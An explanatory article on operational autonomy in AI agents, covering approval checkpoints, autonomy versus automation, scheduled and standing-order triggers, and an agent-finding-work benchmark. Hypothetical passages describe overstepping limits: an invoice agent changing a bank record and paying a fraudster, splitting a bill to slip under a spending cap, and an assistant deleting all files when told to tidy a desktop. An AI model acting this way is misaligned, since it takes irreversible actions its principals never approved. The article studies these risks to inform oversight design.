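# Operational autonomy in AI systems: starting and carrying out tasks without human confirmation of each action

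## What does it mean for an AI system to act on its own?

An AI agent is an AI model that developers have connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take actions and react to their results. The tools may let it search the web, edit files, send email or change a record in a database. With a plain chatbot, a person decides what to do with the text it produces, but an agent's output can change things directly. Operational autonomy is the extent to which such a system starts and carries out tasks without human involvement. A coding agent that asks for approval before every command has little operational autonomy, while one that finds a bug nobody reported and fixes it overnight has a lot.

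Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without settling what it means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) links this ambiguity to a problem for ordinary users, citing a study in which people hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. The related term "agentic AI" is just as unsettled. Many writers use it for any agent, but the OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organisation, reserves it in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods.

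### The loop

Agents built on language models share one basic mechanism, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the model's context. The model uses this context to produce either a final message or a request for an action, called a tool call. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model requests a command that prints the file's current contents. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the context and sends the updated context back to the model, which can then request another action based on the output. The loop repeats, possibly through hundreds of actions for a single request, until the model produces a message with no tool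 call and control returns to the user.

The model only produces text, and the harness carries out the actions described in it. The loop doesn't need a person, so one is involved only if someone adds them. The two obvious places to add a person are before the first pass, when something starts the loop, and between the model's request for an action and the harness running it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, therefore treat approval checkpoints in the harness as what governs an agent's autonomy.

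### Starting a task and carrying it out

Operational autonomy has two parts: initiation and execution. Initiation is the event or decision that starts a task. Execution is choosing and taking the actions that carry it out. A system can be autonomous in one without being autonomous in the other.

OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* describes a cook who asks a digital assistant for help baking a good chocolate cake tonight. The assistant works out the ingredients and looks for vendors. The cook never listed those steps, so the assistant is largely choosing how to carry out the task, whereas a script would run steps that somebody had fixed beforehand. But the cook decided to make a cake, and the assistant would have done nothing without the request.

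A system can also start a task on its own but leave the decision to a person. The computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, imagined such an assistant before the technology existed. It notices an email accepting its owner's conference paper, starts looking into travel without being asked, and a little later shows its owner the cheapest and most convenient options. It has not bought a ticket, and the owner still has to choose.

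Searching travel databases is already execution, so a stricter example is needed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on five levels. At the lowest, an agent may notice that its user has opened a search engine and suggest some queries, but it runs none of them until the user approves. The agent can take all the initiative while the user keeps control of every action.

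The distinction between starting tasks and carrying them out without confirmation matters because a safeguard on one does little for the other. An agent that needs approval for every action may still pester people all day with proposals. If an agent never starts tasks on its own, it can still do plenty of harm once somebody gives it one, as the next example shows.

### What a confirmation looks like

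OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes the case of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that responds by deleting all the files. The user authorised the task but never approved the deletion. Per-action confirmation closes this gap by requiring a person to approve a specific action before the agent takes it.

When a coding agent needs confirmation for an action, it typically pauses and shows the user the exact command the model has requested, perhaps with a line about its purpose. The user can allow or refuse the command, and many products also let the user allow all commands of that kind from then on. If the user allows it, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the model's context, and continues the loop. If the user refuses, the command doesn't run, and the user can type what they would have preferred. Claude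 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval of each action by default, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

The command in Bolin's example only prints a file, so the user has little to consider before approving it. The decision matters more when the same menu appears for a command that deletes a folder. The *Model Spec* gives deleting a file and sending an email as examples of actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, so refusing them is useful only before they happen.

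This kind of confirmation covers one specific action. A user who approves a plan such as "first tidy the files, then run the tests" has not confirmed any particular command, because the model will choose the commands later. A user who answers a question about what they meant has not confirmed an action either. Once the user picks "allow from now on", later commands of that kind run under a general permission, and the user no longer confirms each one.

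The harness need not control permissions alone. In Codex, Bolin explains, the context sent to the model includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission to run a command. The arrangement therefore depends partly on a software check and partly on the model following its instructions.

### What the usual definitions leave out

In most published definitions, an autonomous system operates without people to some extent. The definitions differ on which activities this includes, and several include only carrying out tasks, not starting them.

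Wooldridge and Jennings explicitly separate autonomy from taking the initiative, which they call pro-activeness. Their autonomous agents operate "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over their own actions and internal state. An agent that waits forever for an order could therefore count as fully autonomous. The companies' definitions also leave out initiation, though less explicitly. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", without specifying where the tasks come from. In a definition from Anthropic, which Lassiter and Bent quote next to OpenAI's, language models direct their own processes and tool use, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". This definition doesn't specify who chose the task, or whether anybody did.

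Wooldridge and Jennings offer no scale for how autonomous a system is. The definition common in robotics, which Feng and colleagues take as their starting point, adds duration: autonomy is "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". That suits a rover or a warehouse robot but fits software less well, since an agent can take many consequential actions in a minute. A machine that repeats one motion for a month would also meet the definition without choosing anything. The OECD's *What is AI?* instead defines autonomy as the degree to which a system "can learn or act without human involvement" after humans have delegated autonomy and automated a process. This is a better way to describe amount, but it groups learning with acting, so a system that updates itself unattended and affects nothing outside itself would count as autonomous, as would one that moves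 money. It also makes automation part of the definition of autonomy.

Definitions also differ on what kind of property autonomy is. Those that use "ability" or "can" describe what a system could do if people left it alone. OpenAI's definition uses "accomplish", which also requires success, so an agent that worked unattended all night but failed at the task would hardly qualify. Feng and colleagues deliberately define autonomy differently, as the extent to which an agent's developers have designed it to operate without user involvement, and developers can set that extent as they like. For Anthropic, autonomy emerges in each deployment from the model's behaviour, the product's design and the way the user supervises, and is not a fixed feature of a model or system.

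These last two views are closer than they look, because a developer decides which settings exist and which is the default, and a user then picks one and decides how closely to watch. Claude Code is the same product, and can run on the same model, whether it uses its default settings or has every action approved in advance, but its autonomy differs a great deal between the two. Anthropic's wording therefore better describes what happens in practice, although Feng and colleagues' wording is more useful to somebody building an agent, because it refers to something they can change.

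Anthropic's account is also the only one of the six that clearly covers both starting tasks and carrying them out. At the high end, the agent chooses both the task and the method, with hardly any human involvement. The account's weakness is imprecision. Anthropic acknowledges that it uses the term informally and doesn't attempt a precise formal definition. The account also doesn't distinguish human direction from human oversight, though an agent can have one without the other. For example, a person might give an agent no instructions for hours but read every line it writes.

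Feng and colleagues measure an agent's autonomy by its user's involvement, and they define the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services, whether a person or another AI system. An agent that checks every step with a second agent therefore has low autonomy, even if no human is involved. And if an agent starts a task nobody requested, that task has no user, so there is no user involvement to measure. Defining operational autonomy by human involvement, both in starting a task and in carrying out each step, avoids both problems.

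### Capability, agency and moral autonomy

Capability is how well a system does a task. People easily confuse it with autonomy because the two have risen together. *Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found the same confusion in legal definitions, which consistently conflate what a model can do with how developers have built the agent around it. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two by noting that a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre agent can run unattended if its task is simple and well-scoped.

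Autonomy and capability aren't completely separate. OpenAI describes agents that halt when they fail and hand control back to the user, and a weaker agent will presumably do that more often. A developer can always give a capable agent less autonomy than it could handle. A developer can also give an agent more autonomy than it can handle, but it will then do poor work that nobody is checking.

Agency is harder to define because writers use the word in several ways. Wooldridge and Jennings use it for a set of properties that includes autonomy. Feng and colleagues define it as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, where "intention" means only an impetus for action. In practice, they say, agency depends heavily on which tools an agent has. They use two examples to distinguish it from autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background of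 an application and performs many calculations without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but regularly stops to request feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Distinguishing agency from autonomy gives whoever is responsible for an agent two separate things to adjust. If they worry that the agent will send an embarrassing email, they can remove the email tool, which reduces its agency. Or they can keep the tool and require approval before each message, which reduces its autonomy but leaves it able to do the job.

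The third confusion comes from philosophy. In the tradition that runs from Immanuel Kant, people are autonomous if they give themselves their own ends, or their own moral law, instead of taking these from somebody else. Operational autonomy does not require this. The cake-baking assistant chooses many intermediate goals, such as finding a shop that sells cocoa, but they all serve an end that the cook supplied. OpenAI rejects the stronger kind of independence as a design aim, at least for its own mission. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models are meant to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

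The OECD makes the broader claim that the setting of an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who originated its development. This is true, but it doesn't show that a person chose each of the system's aims. The OECD accepts in the same text that a system may develop implicit sub-objectives, and that engineers may not know what objectives a system has learned from training data. Still, an aim that nobody chose falls short of an end that a system has given itself in Kant's sense, and we could not tell the two apart from a record of unattended actions, however long.

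## How does autonomy differ from automation?

Autonomy involves more than acting without human confirmation. A company's payroll program may start at 2 a.m. every day, calculate everyone's wages and send the payments to the bank without anyone's approval. If the absence of confirmation were enough, this program would be among the company's most autonomous systems, and programs like it existed decades before AI agents.

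Newer software that includes a language model runs unattended just as routinely. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), office workflows typically start on an event or a schedule and then run with nobody present. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows that contain a language model on n8n, a platform where people build automations by connecting ready-made blocks. In 68.32% of them, the model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, without any human approval that the researchers could detect. Only 2.78% had an approval step before an outside action. Many public workflows are templates or tutorials, so the percentages may differ in business use. Still, few people would call a workflow autonomous just because it sorts incoming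 email every fifteen minutes with nobody watching.

One way to distinguish autonomy from automation is by what the system is made of. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous agent partly by its freedom to act without approval at each step, and excludes traditional automation because it doesn't use AI. That excludes the payroll program but settles few other cases. If a developer added a language model to write a friendly line on each payslip, the program would use AI and still decide nothing about anyone's pay. *ASTELD* also requires that the model form plans, which separates autonomy from automation better than the use of AI does.

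Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, asked whether a definition of an agent then in use would include a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month. Under their own definition, an agent senses its surroundings and acts on them over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program doesn't qualify because its payments don't normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until something calls it again. A thermostat does qualify, since the heating it switches on changes the temperature it reads next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result and expected their definition to leave some borderline cases unclear.

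Franklin and Graesser's test identifies the loop on which every AI agent runs, but not who chose the responses. Someone decided in advance everything a thermostat can do, for example. Franklin and Graesser list "actions are not scripted" only as an optional property that some agents have. That property matters more than the loop to anyone deciding whether to let a system run unattended.

### Who chooses the steps, and when

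The payroll program carries out actions that a programmer chose, perhaps years ago, and the company relies on those choices every night. An AI agent chooses some of its actions itself during the run, based on the results so far.

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) uses "automation" for running predefined tasks exactly as specified and "autonomy" for choosing how to reach a goal within set limits. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), which reports on a global bank's trial of ten agent platforms, places systems on a continuum based on how much the system decides while running about what to do and how to do it, and how much its designers decided beforehand.

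Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide, draws a distinction widely cited among developers. It divides systems that use language models into workflows, in which prewritten code sets the path, and agents, in which the model directs the process. Both contain a model, so the presence of AI does not determine whether a system is autonomous or automated.

A script follows a procedure that already contains the steps, whereas an agent can be given a goal and left to work out the steps itself. A procedure has no step for a case its writer never imagined. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, observe that an automated system may then have to halt or wait for a person. Lassiter and Bent describe the same limit in an older kind of agent that worked purely by condition-action rules and could act only in situations its designers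 had fully considered.

A script's author writes down every step, so people can list in advance what the script might do. This is usually impractical for an agent, even though its list of tools is short, because a tool that sends email can send any text to any address, and a tool that runs commands can do nearly anything the computer can.

### One invoice, three designs

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for €4,000, and the company has to check it and pay it.

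In the first design, a new message in the accounts mailbox triggers a fixed script. The script takes the order number and the amount from set positions on the supplier's usual form, finds the purchase order and compares the amounts. If they match, it pays the bank account in the supplier's record; otherwise, it queues the invoice for a clerk. Dumas and colleagues give a similar example of automated execution, in which a bot extracts data from emailed invoices and enters it in another system.

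The second design differs only in that a language model reads the invoice, whatever its layout, and returns the order number and the amount. The same code as before then does the comparison and either pays or queues the invoice. Tang and colleagues describe a real workflow of this kind, although it tracks invoice payments and doesn't make them. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, a workplace chat application, and software turns the image into text. Anthropic's Claude model picks out fields such as the vendor and the amount due. Fixed code then repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with a database and determines the next action. In ambiguous cases, the workflow sends a message to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

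In this design, the model has considerable influence because later steps depend on the fields it extracts, but it takes no outside action itself. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) still classifies a system as a rule-based workflow if the extracted information only fills in or routes fixed steps. That seems right, because people chose every step that uses the values the model supplies.

In the third design, the company gives an AI agent access to the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank, and tells it to keep suppliers paid, without specifying the steps. For a routine invoice, the agent will probably read the message, look up the order, compare the amounts and pay. A log of its actions could look just like the script's.

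The supplier's email starts the task in all three designs, so up to this point they differ only in how they carry it out. (An agent can also run on a nightly schedule, as payroll does.) But an agent given an instruction as broad as "keep suppliers paid" might start tasks that no email prompted, such as asking a supplier for a bill that hasn't arrived.

### When the invoice changes

The next invoice from the same supplier has a new bank account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a criminal may have got into its email and changed the number, which is a common form of payment fraud.

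The result depends on how the programmer wrote the payment step. The version above pays the account in the supplier's record and ignores the new number on the invoice. This defeats the fraudster, but it also sends the money to the wrong place if the supplier really has changed accounts. A script that took the number from the invoice would pay the fraudster. Either way, anyone who can read the code can work out the result before the invoice arrives.

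The workflow with a language model behaves almost identically. The model may pick up the new number even from a sentence buried in the email, but the number has no effect if no later step uses it. A programmer could add a step that compares the number with the record and alerts a clerk. The design does add the risk that the model will misread its input. As Tang and colleagues point out, the checks in their invoice workflow mainly target malformed, inconsistent, duplicated or ambiguous output, so an amount that is well-formed and plausible but wrong could get through.

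The agent has many options, and nobody has listed them all. It could hold the payment and ask a person, or find a phone number on an old contract and ask a clerk to call it. It could reply to the email to ask whether the change is genuine, which looks careful but doesn't help if the criminal controls the mailbox. It could also update the supplier's record and pay, because it was told to keep suppliers paid. The model's training and the wording of the instruction make some of these actions more likely than others, but nobody at the company chose which one the agent would take.

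The agent does better when the currency changes. Suppose the order is for 4,000 euros and the bill is for 4,000 US dollars. If the script compares only the numbers, it finds a match and pays 4,000 euros. If it can't read the unfamiliar currency sign, the invoice goes to the clerk. In the workflow, the model will read the dollars correctly, but its answer has to fit a form that the programmer designed, and if the form has no field for currency, the currency is lost. The agent can look up the exchange rate, see that the bill and the order disagree, check the contract and write to the supplier, or pay in dollars from another account, even if nobody planned for dollars. When no clerk is available, only the agent has much chance of paying a legitimate foreign bill correctly.

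When a script meets something new, it halts only if one of its steps fails. Otherwise it carries on with the wrong thing. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) gave a script and an agent the same job: fetching mammography and breast ultrasound reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website. The script sometimes mistook the largest frame on the page for the report, or read a frame that was still loading. Over two rounds, it collected reports incorrectly five times, and the developers traced these errors to this fault through the logs.

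The script still did better than the agent. It was right in 98.90% of its decisions about which documents to collect, against 96.49% for the agent. It took 16 seconds per patient against 207, and cost 3 cents per report against about 19. The agent was also less consistent, missing five reports in the first round and none a week later with the same patients. (Schulz and colleagues also report that both systems collected every expected report for every registered patient, which is hard to square with the five that the agent missed.)

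This comparison put the agent at a disadvantage. The website's layout didn't change during the study, so the agent never had to adapt, and adaptability is supposed to justify its cost. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model that is now old. It also didn't have much autonomy, because the developers gave it the steps in order and left the filtering, downloading and duplicate checks to fixed code. The study is decent evidence that a script suits a stable, repetitive job, but it provides almost no evidence about cases like invoices in unexpected currencies.

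Developers mostly seem to agree that stable jobs suit fixed workflows better than agents. Anthropic recommends using the simplest system that works and reserving agents for problems whose steps nobody can predict. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026), a paper on software for modelling debris flows, explains that when a fixed series of programs must run every time, an agent has to rediscover the right order on each run and may get it wrong. Ali and colleagues found that most of the company systems they observed were workflows with some agentic steps, and they suggest using the least autonomy that reliably does the job.

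### What approving a goal approves

A manager who approves the payment script approves everything it can do. The script either pays an invoice to the account on record or sends it to the clerk's queue, and the manager, or somebody the manager trusts, can examine the code for both outcomes. Nobody confirms each payment individually because the manager's approval in effect covers them all.

A script lets people inspect every kind of action before it happens, but they may well not do so. Few managers read code, and Schulz and colleagues put their script to work without knowing that it would sometimes fetch the wrong thing. Inspection also has limits, because one kind of action can cover many cases. Approving a script that pays whatever account number is on the invoice means approving payments to any account in the world.

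A manager who approves the goal "keep suppliers paid" can't read the agent's steps in advance, because the model will produce them later in response to events. These steps might include emailing a supplier, altering a bank record or making a payment in dollars. The manager approves an outcome and trusts the agent with the means. According to Anthropic's guide, whoever uses an agent must have "some level of trust in its decision-making".

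Managers often give people a goal without listing the permitted actions, as when they tell a new accounts clerk to "keep the suppliers paid." But the clerk shares much of the manager's understanding of what no company would want, has a job to lose, and will probably ask before changing a bank record. A manager who has tested a particular agent or used it for a long time may have reason to expect similar restraint from it. That reason comes from the agent's record, not from the instruction, and it is weakest in unusual cases, where the agent's freedom matters most.

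The obvious remedy is to attach limits to the goal. Calvanese and colleagues call a set of limits a frame and contrast it with a list of steps. In their example, an agent must reject student assignments submitted after the deadline. A list of steps would have it retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in a database and email the student. A single prohibition against deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student could replace the list. The agent could then decide, for instance, whether to send the email or update the database first. For purchasing, they mention spending limits and a rule that a second person must approve purchases, which a central payment system can enforce.

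If software enforces the limits in such a frame, a manager can know some things the agent will not do, even without knowing what it will do. This is a large improvement on approving only the goal. But someone has to think of each limit beforehand, so unforeseen cases are again a problem. A cap of €5,000 per payment does not stop an agent from splitting a €9,000 bill into two payments, or from emailing the company's bank balance to reassure a supplier.

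### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sceptic could argue that autonomy and automation don't really differ. A language model is a program, a fixed set of numbers and operations, and with its randomness turned off it gives much the same output for the same input. Scripts also respond to circumstances. The script that Schulz and colleagues built had four ways of getting a report from the website and tried them in order until one worked, which looks rather like an agent recovering from a failure.

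Both points are true, and Franklin and Graesser had already granted that every software agent is a program. But a person wrote each of the script's four methods, put them in order and decided when it should move on to the next. Nobody wrote the model a rule about what this company should do when a supplier changes banks. Its response results from its training, the instruction and the documents in its context. We have to run the model to find out what the response is, and one run doesn't tell us much about how it would respond to a slightly different invoice. The contrast therefore depends on whether a person decided the step beforehand, in a form that somebody could read, and not on whether the machine is deterministic.

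How easily people can read and predict a system distinguishes autonomy from automation less well than the share of decisions the system makes during a run. A payroll system that dozens of programmers have patched for thirty years is automated, but it may surprise everyone who works on it. An agent whose only tool pays approved orders can't surprise anyone much. Both predictability and the share of decisions are matters of degree.

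Many designs fall between automation and autonomy. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) presents a system for assigning customs codes whose stages follow the tariff's chapters, headings and subheadings, with the model working only inside each stage. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) describes a method for adding a model to an existing process at a single task, at a branching point or over selected stretches. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) sorts systems by whether their structure comes from a fixed template, is set just before a run or is set during one. Anthropic's two-way division has an awkward case in the design where a central model decides what the subtasks are and hands them to other models, which Anthropic counts as a workflow.

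Dumas and colleagues replace the single line from manual to automated with a triangle whose corners are human, rule-based and agentic execution. They also separate who carries out an activity from who directs the whole process. For example, a detective may direct an investigation and have an agent look for patterns in the digital evidence.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) consider "autonomous system" a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform competently in every situation, while even a thermostat can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. Like Anthropic, they think autonomy depends on the circumstances and isn't a component that a developer can install. They also separate two meanings of the word, self-directedness (freedom from outside control) and self-sufficiency (the ability to manage alone). An invoice agent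 that is free to change bank records but can't recognise a fraud has a lot of self-directedness and too little self-sufficiency, a combination that Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust.

They warned that software that works well within its designed range may fail badly once conditions change. The warning predates agents built on language models, but it probably applies more strongly to them, since their range is much wider and harder to define. An agent is less likely than a script to stop at the edge of its range, because it nearly always has something plausible to do next.

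The terms "automated" and "autonomous" therefore describe single decisions much better than whole systems. The EU's AI Act excludes software that runs purely on rules people wrote, so it will have to deal with systems that only partly fit that description. For a single decision, it is usually clear whether a person chose the step beforehand or the system chose it during the run, even in a mixed design. Who makes the choice can also change while the model stays the same. If the company replaces the invoice agent's general access to the bank with a tool that pays only approved orders, and only to accounts already on record, whoever keeps the records once again chooses the bank account.

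## What starts a task when nobody has asked for it?

An invoice agent told to keep suppliers paid may ask a supplier for a late bill without an email prompting it, but something still has to start the agent. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that a background program stores the schedules and starts the model when a scheduled task is due.

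A timer can start an agent without determining its task. A timer that runs a payroll script determines both when the work starts and what it is, because the script can do only one thing. If the timer instead starts an agent to look for work, the model decides whether there is a task and which one.

### From a request to a task nobody named

A system decides the least when a user requests the task. The user decides what the task is and that it should start now, and the system chooses at most the steps.

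When a clock starts a task, a person still decides the task and the time, but in advance, so they can't judge whether the task makes sense on a particular day. The agent may also have some control over the timing. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, a repeating job can propose its next run time, which the software keeps within limits set by a person. If a user starts a repeating job from the chat without giving an interval, the agent can choose any gap between one minute and one hour.

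When an outside event starts a task, the person has chosen which kind of event counts and what should follow, but doesn't control when it happens. An OpenClaw job can start when a program finishes, for instance, or when the word "ERROR" appears in a log. The owner can also leave an instruction such as "when someone mentions the launch checklist, remind me to confirm the rollback owner". OpenClaw's *Standing intents* describes how simple rules match these instructions by keyword, without calling a model. By default, an instruction fires at most three times, with a day between firings, and expires after 90 days.

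Event triggers can let strangers start an agent. If an agent reacts to every incoming email, anyone who knows the address can set it off. OpenClaw's *Automation* therefore recommends an email plugin that responds only to approved senders and reads their messages in an isolated session.

A standing mandate is a general instruction that lets an agent find and start tasks nobody has specified. The agent decides which tasks to do within the area of work and limits that a person has set. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* calls this "permanent operating authority" and recommends that each mandate include its scope, its triggers, which actions need approval and when the agent should stop and ask.

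How much a standing order leaves to the agent depends on its wording. One of OpenClaw's examples, a weekly status report due every Friday at 4 p.m. with five listed steps, is hardly more than a scheduled job. In another, the agent monitors a computer system, restarts any service that has gone down, and alerts the owner if the restart fails twice. The agent finds these tasks itself, but the owner has already listed the problems and the responses. The broadest kind of order is "do whatever you think is best", which OpenClaw advises against on the first day. OpenClaw also warns that "standing orders without triggers become suggestions", so even an order that broad needs something to start the agent.

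An agent decides the most when it sets itself a new task while doing another, because the person chose only the original task. These cases are hard to identify because most unrequested steps serve the original request. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a customer who wants the boots in an order changed to size 8 but can't remember the order number or the email address on the account. A good agent uses the customer's name and ZIP code to find the account, uses the account to find the order, and then finds the right boots. They call this kind of search "vertical" proactivity because the agent could not have known what to look for until it had found something else.

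All of that is still part of the customer's task. But suppose the agent notices in the order history that the shop charged the customer twice in March, and issues a refund. The refund would make sense even if the customer changed their mind about the boots, so the agent has started a second task.

OpenClaw experimented with a feature called inferred commitments, which extracted follow-ups from the owner's conversations and brought them up later without a request. OpenClaw removed the feature in version 2026.8.1 and now directs users to create an explicit scheduled job instead. If a user asks for much the same thing several times, the agent can still offer to schedule the work, but it describes the schedule in plain words and creates the job only after the user agrees.

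### OpenClaw's half-hourly check

According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the software creates one job during setup, called "Proactive check". It runs every 30 minutes by default, though the model provider can set a different default interval. The owner can give the job a short note, such as "Check for newly blocked work. Report only actionable changes."

At 10:00 the timer fires. If the agent is busy, the job waits. If the owner has deliberately left the job's notes empty, the software skips the check without running the model. Otherwise it adds the instructions and notes to the model's context and starts the loop. The model can look through whatever its tools can access and judges whether anything needs doing. If a colleague can't continue without a file from the owner, the agent might message the owner or, if its permissions allow, send the file itself. If nothing needs doing, the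 model returns a fixed code word, which the software doesn't deliver, so the owner sees no trace of the check in the chat. The agent can revise its notes before the next check at 10:30.

Older descriptions of OpenClaw call this feature the "heartbeat". In summer 2026 it was still a separate mechanism, which OpenClaw described as a turn every half hour that covered the inbox, calendar and notifications together. OpenClaw has since retired it, and an upgrade command converts existing heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. The owner can edit, pause or delete these jobs, and if the default check is deleted, restarting the software doesn't bring it back.

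Commercial products offer much the same thing. Anthropic's Claude Tag lets a team give Claude standing work from its chat channels. In one recipe from Anthropic's *Set up routines*, Claude checks an alerting dashboard every two hours, compares it with its last state and posts a first diagnosis of anything new. If nothing has changed, it posts nothing. Such a routine keeps running after the person who created it leaves the organisation, unless somebody also removes them from the channel. Anyone else in the channel can switch it off.

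### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Each silent check involves judging whether to act, a problem researchers worked on long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as its user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user or filled in an appointment without asking.

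Horvitz's rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected value for the user. Each option has one value if the user wants the task done and another if not. Suppose they are as follows:

| | User wants the task | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −4 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking about a wanted task is worth slightly less than just doing it, because the user has to answer. Asking about an unwanted one is a small nuisance, and doing it is a real one. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the task done, the expected values are:

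- Act: *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4
- Ask: 0.8*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.9*p* − 0.1
- Do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Acting is better than asking when 5*p* − 4 exceeds 0.9*p* − 0.1, which happens when *p* is above 3.9/4.1, or about 0.95. So the agent should do nothing when *p* is below 0.11, ask when it is between 0.11 and 0.95, and act when it is higher.

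Suppose that an unwanted action has a value of −40 instead of −4, perhaps because it deletes something. Acting is then worth 41*p* − 40, which is better than asking only when *p* is above 39.9/40.1, or about 0.995. An agent that is 97% sure should therefore act when the value is −4 and ask when it is −40. The lower threshold stays at 0.11 because it compares asking with doing nothing, so the value of an unwanted action doesn't affect it.

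The values also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

If an agent runs when nobody is around to ask, it has to choose between acting and doing nothing. Under the rule, with the original values, it should then act whenever *p* is above 0.8. Between 0.8 and 0.95, this means it acts where it would have been better to ask. Scheduled jobs in OpenClaw can put an agent in this position. *Automation payloads* explains that when such a job runs in its own session, no one is present to clarify or approve, and the agent's final reply normally has to be finished work, not a request for input.

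The rule is much harder to apply to a general agent than to the example. LookOut had to estimate only one probability, that this user wanted a calendar for this email, and its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages they had sorted as relevant or irrelevant. An agent with a broad mandate needs an estimate for any task it might consider. A threshold of 0.995 also requires implausibly fine judgement, because over a few dozen tasks an agent that is wrong once in 100 times will usually look the same as one that is wrong once in 200. Horvitz lets designers or users set the thresholds directly instead of calculating them. For OpenClaw's check, the model has to interpret a written instruction, such as to report only changes that need attention.

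### Can agents find the work?

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published the most complete test so far of agents that have to find their own tasks. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) simulated an organisation with employees, projects, business systems and six months of events, and generated the emails, chats, calendars and documents its staff would have had. The test, AutoBuddy-Bench, contains 120 tasks spread across 44 employees. The agent isn't told what the tasks are. It receives one employee's workspace as it stood on a certain day and has to work out what that person still needs to do. The workspace also contains requests the employee has already answered, requests to other people and background material.

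The agent, also called AutoBuddy, first reads the workspace to establish the employee's role and projects. It then rereads the workspace and lists the outstanding tasks, with the messages that support each one. If a listed task matches a real one, the agent carries it out in a new session in which it can send messages and change records. Chen and colleagues authorised all changes in advance. Code, rather than another model, grades the work by comparing the workspace before and after. The agent gets no credit for reporting an email as sent unless the message reached the right mailbox.

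The researchers ran the same agent with 17 different models, three times each. The end-to-end score is the average quality of the work over all the tasks, with a task scored as zero if the agent never found it. Scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.698. The table gives averages per run for five of the models.

| Model | Tasks missed, of 120 | False alarms | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 12 | 0.698 |
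| Grok 4.7 | 7 | 74 | 0.635 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 13 | 0.541 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23 | 20 | 0.470 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 127 | 0.234 |

Weak models failed mostly because they didn't find the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed half the tasks, and those misses accounted for 65% of the credit it lost. When models missed a task, they usually missed one request and found several others, so they had read the workspace but overlooked or misread something.

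Models in the middle generally found the tasks but didn't finish them. Five of them made the required kind of change, such as sending the email or updating the record, in only 72 to 78% of the tasks they had found. They often stopped to ask a question.

The five strongest models missed only three to nine tasks per run and lost credit mostly while doing the work. In one case, a colleague asked in a chat which jobs in an experiment had failed, and complained that nothing had arrived by email. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the two failed jobs and emailed the reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol found the same jobs and reasons, but replied in the chat and scored zero. Its task list had left out "by email". Operations in business systems were hardest for the strong models, because the agent had to change every record that a policy covered and no others.

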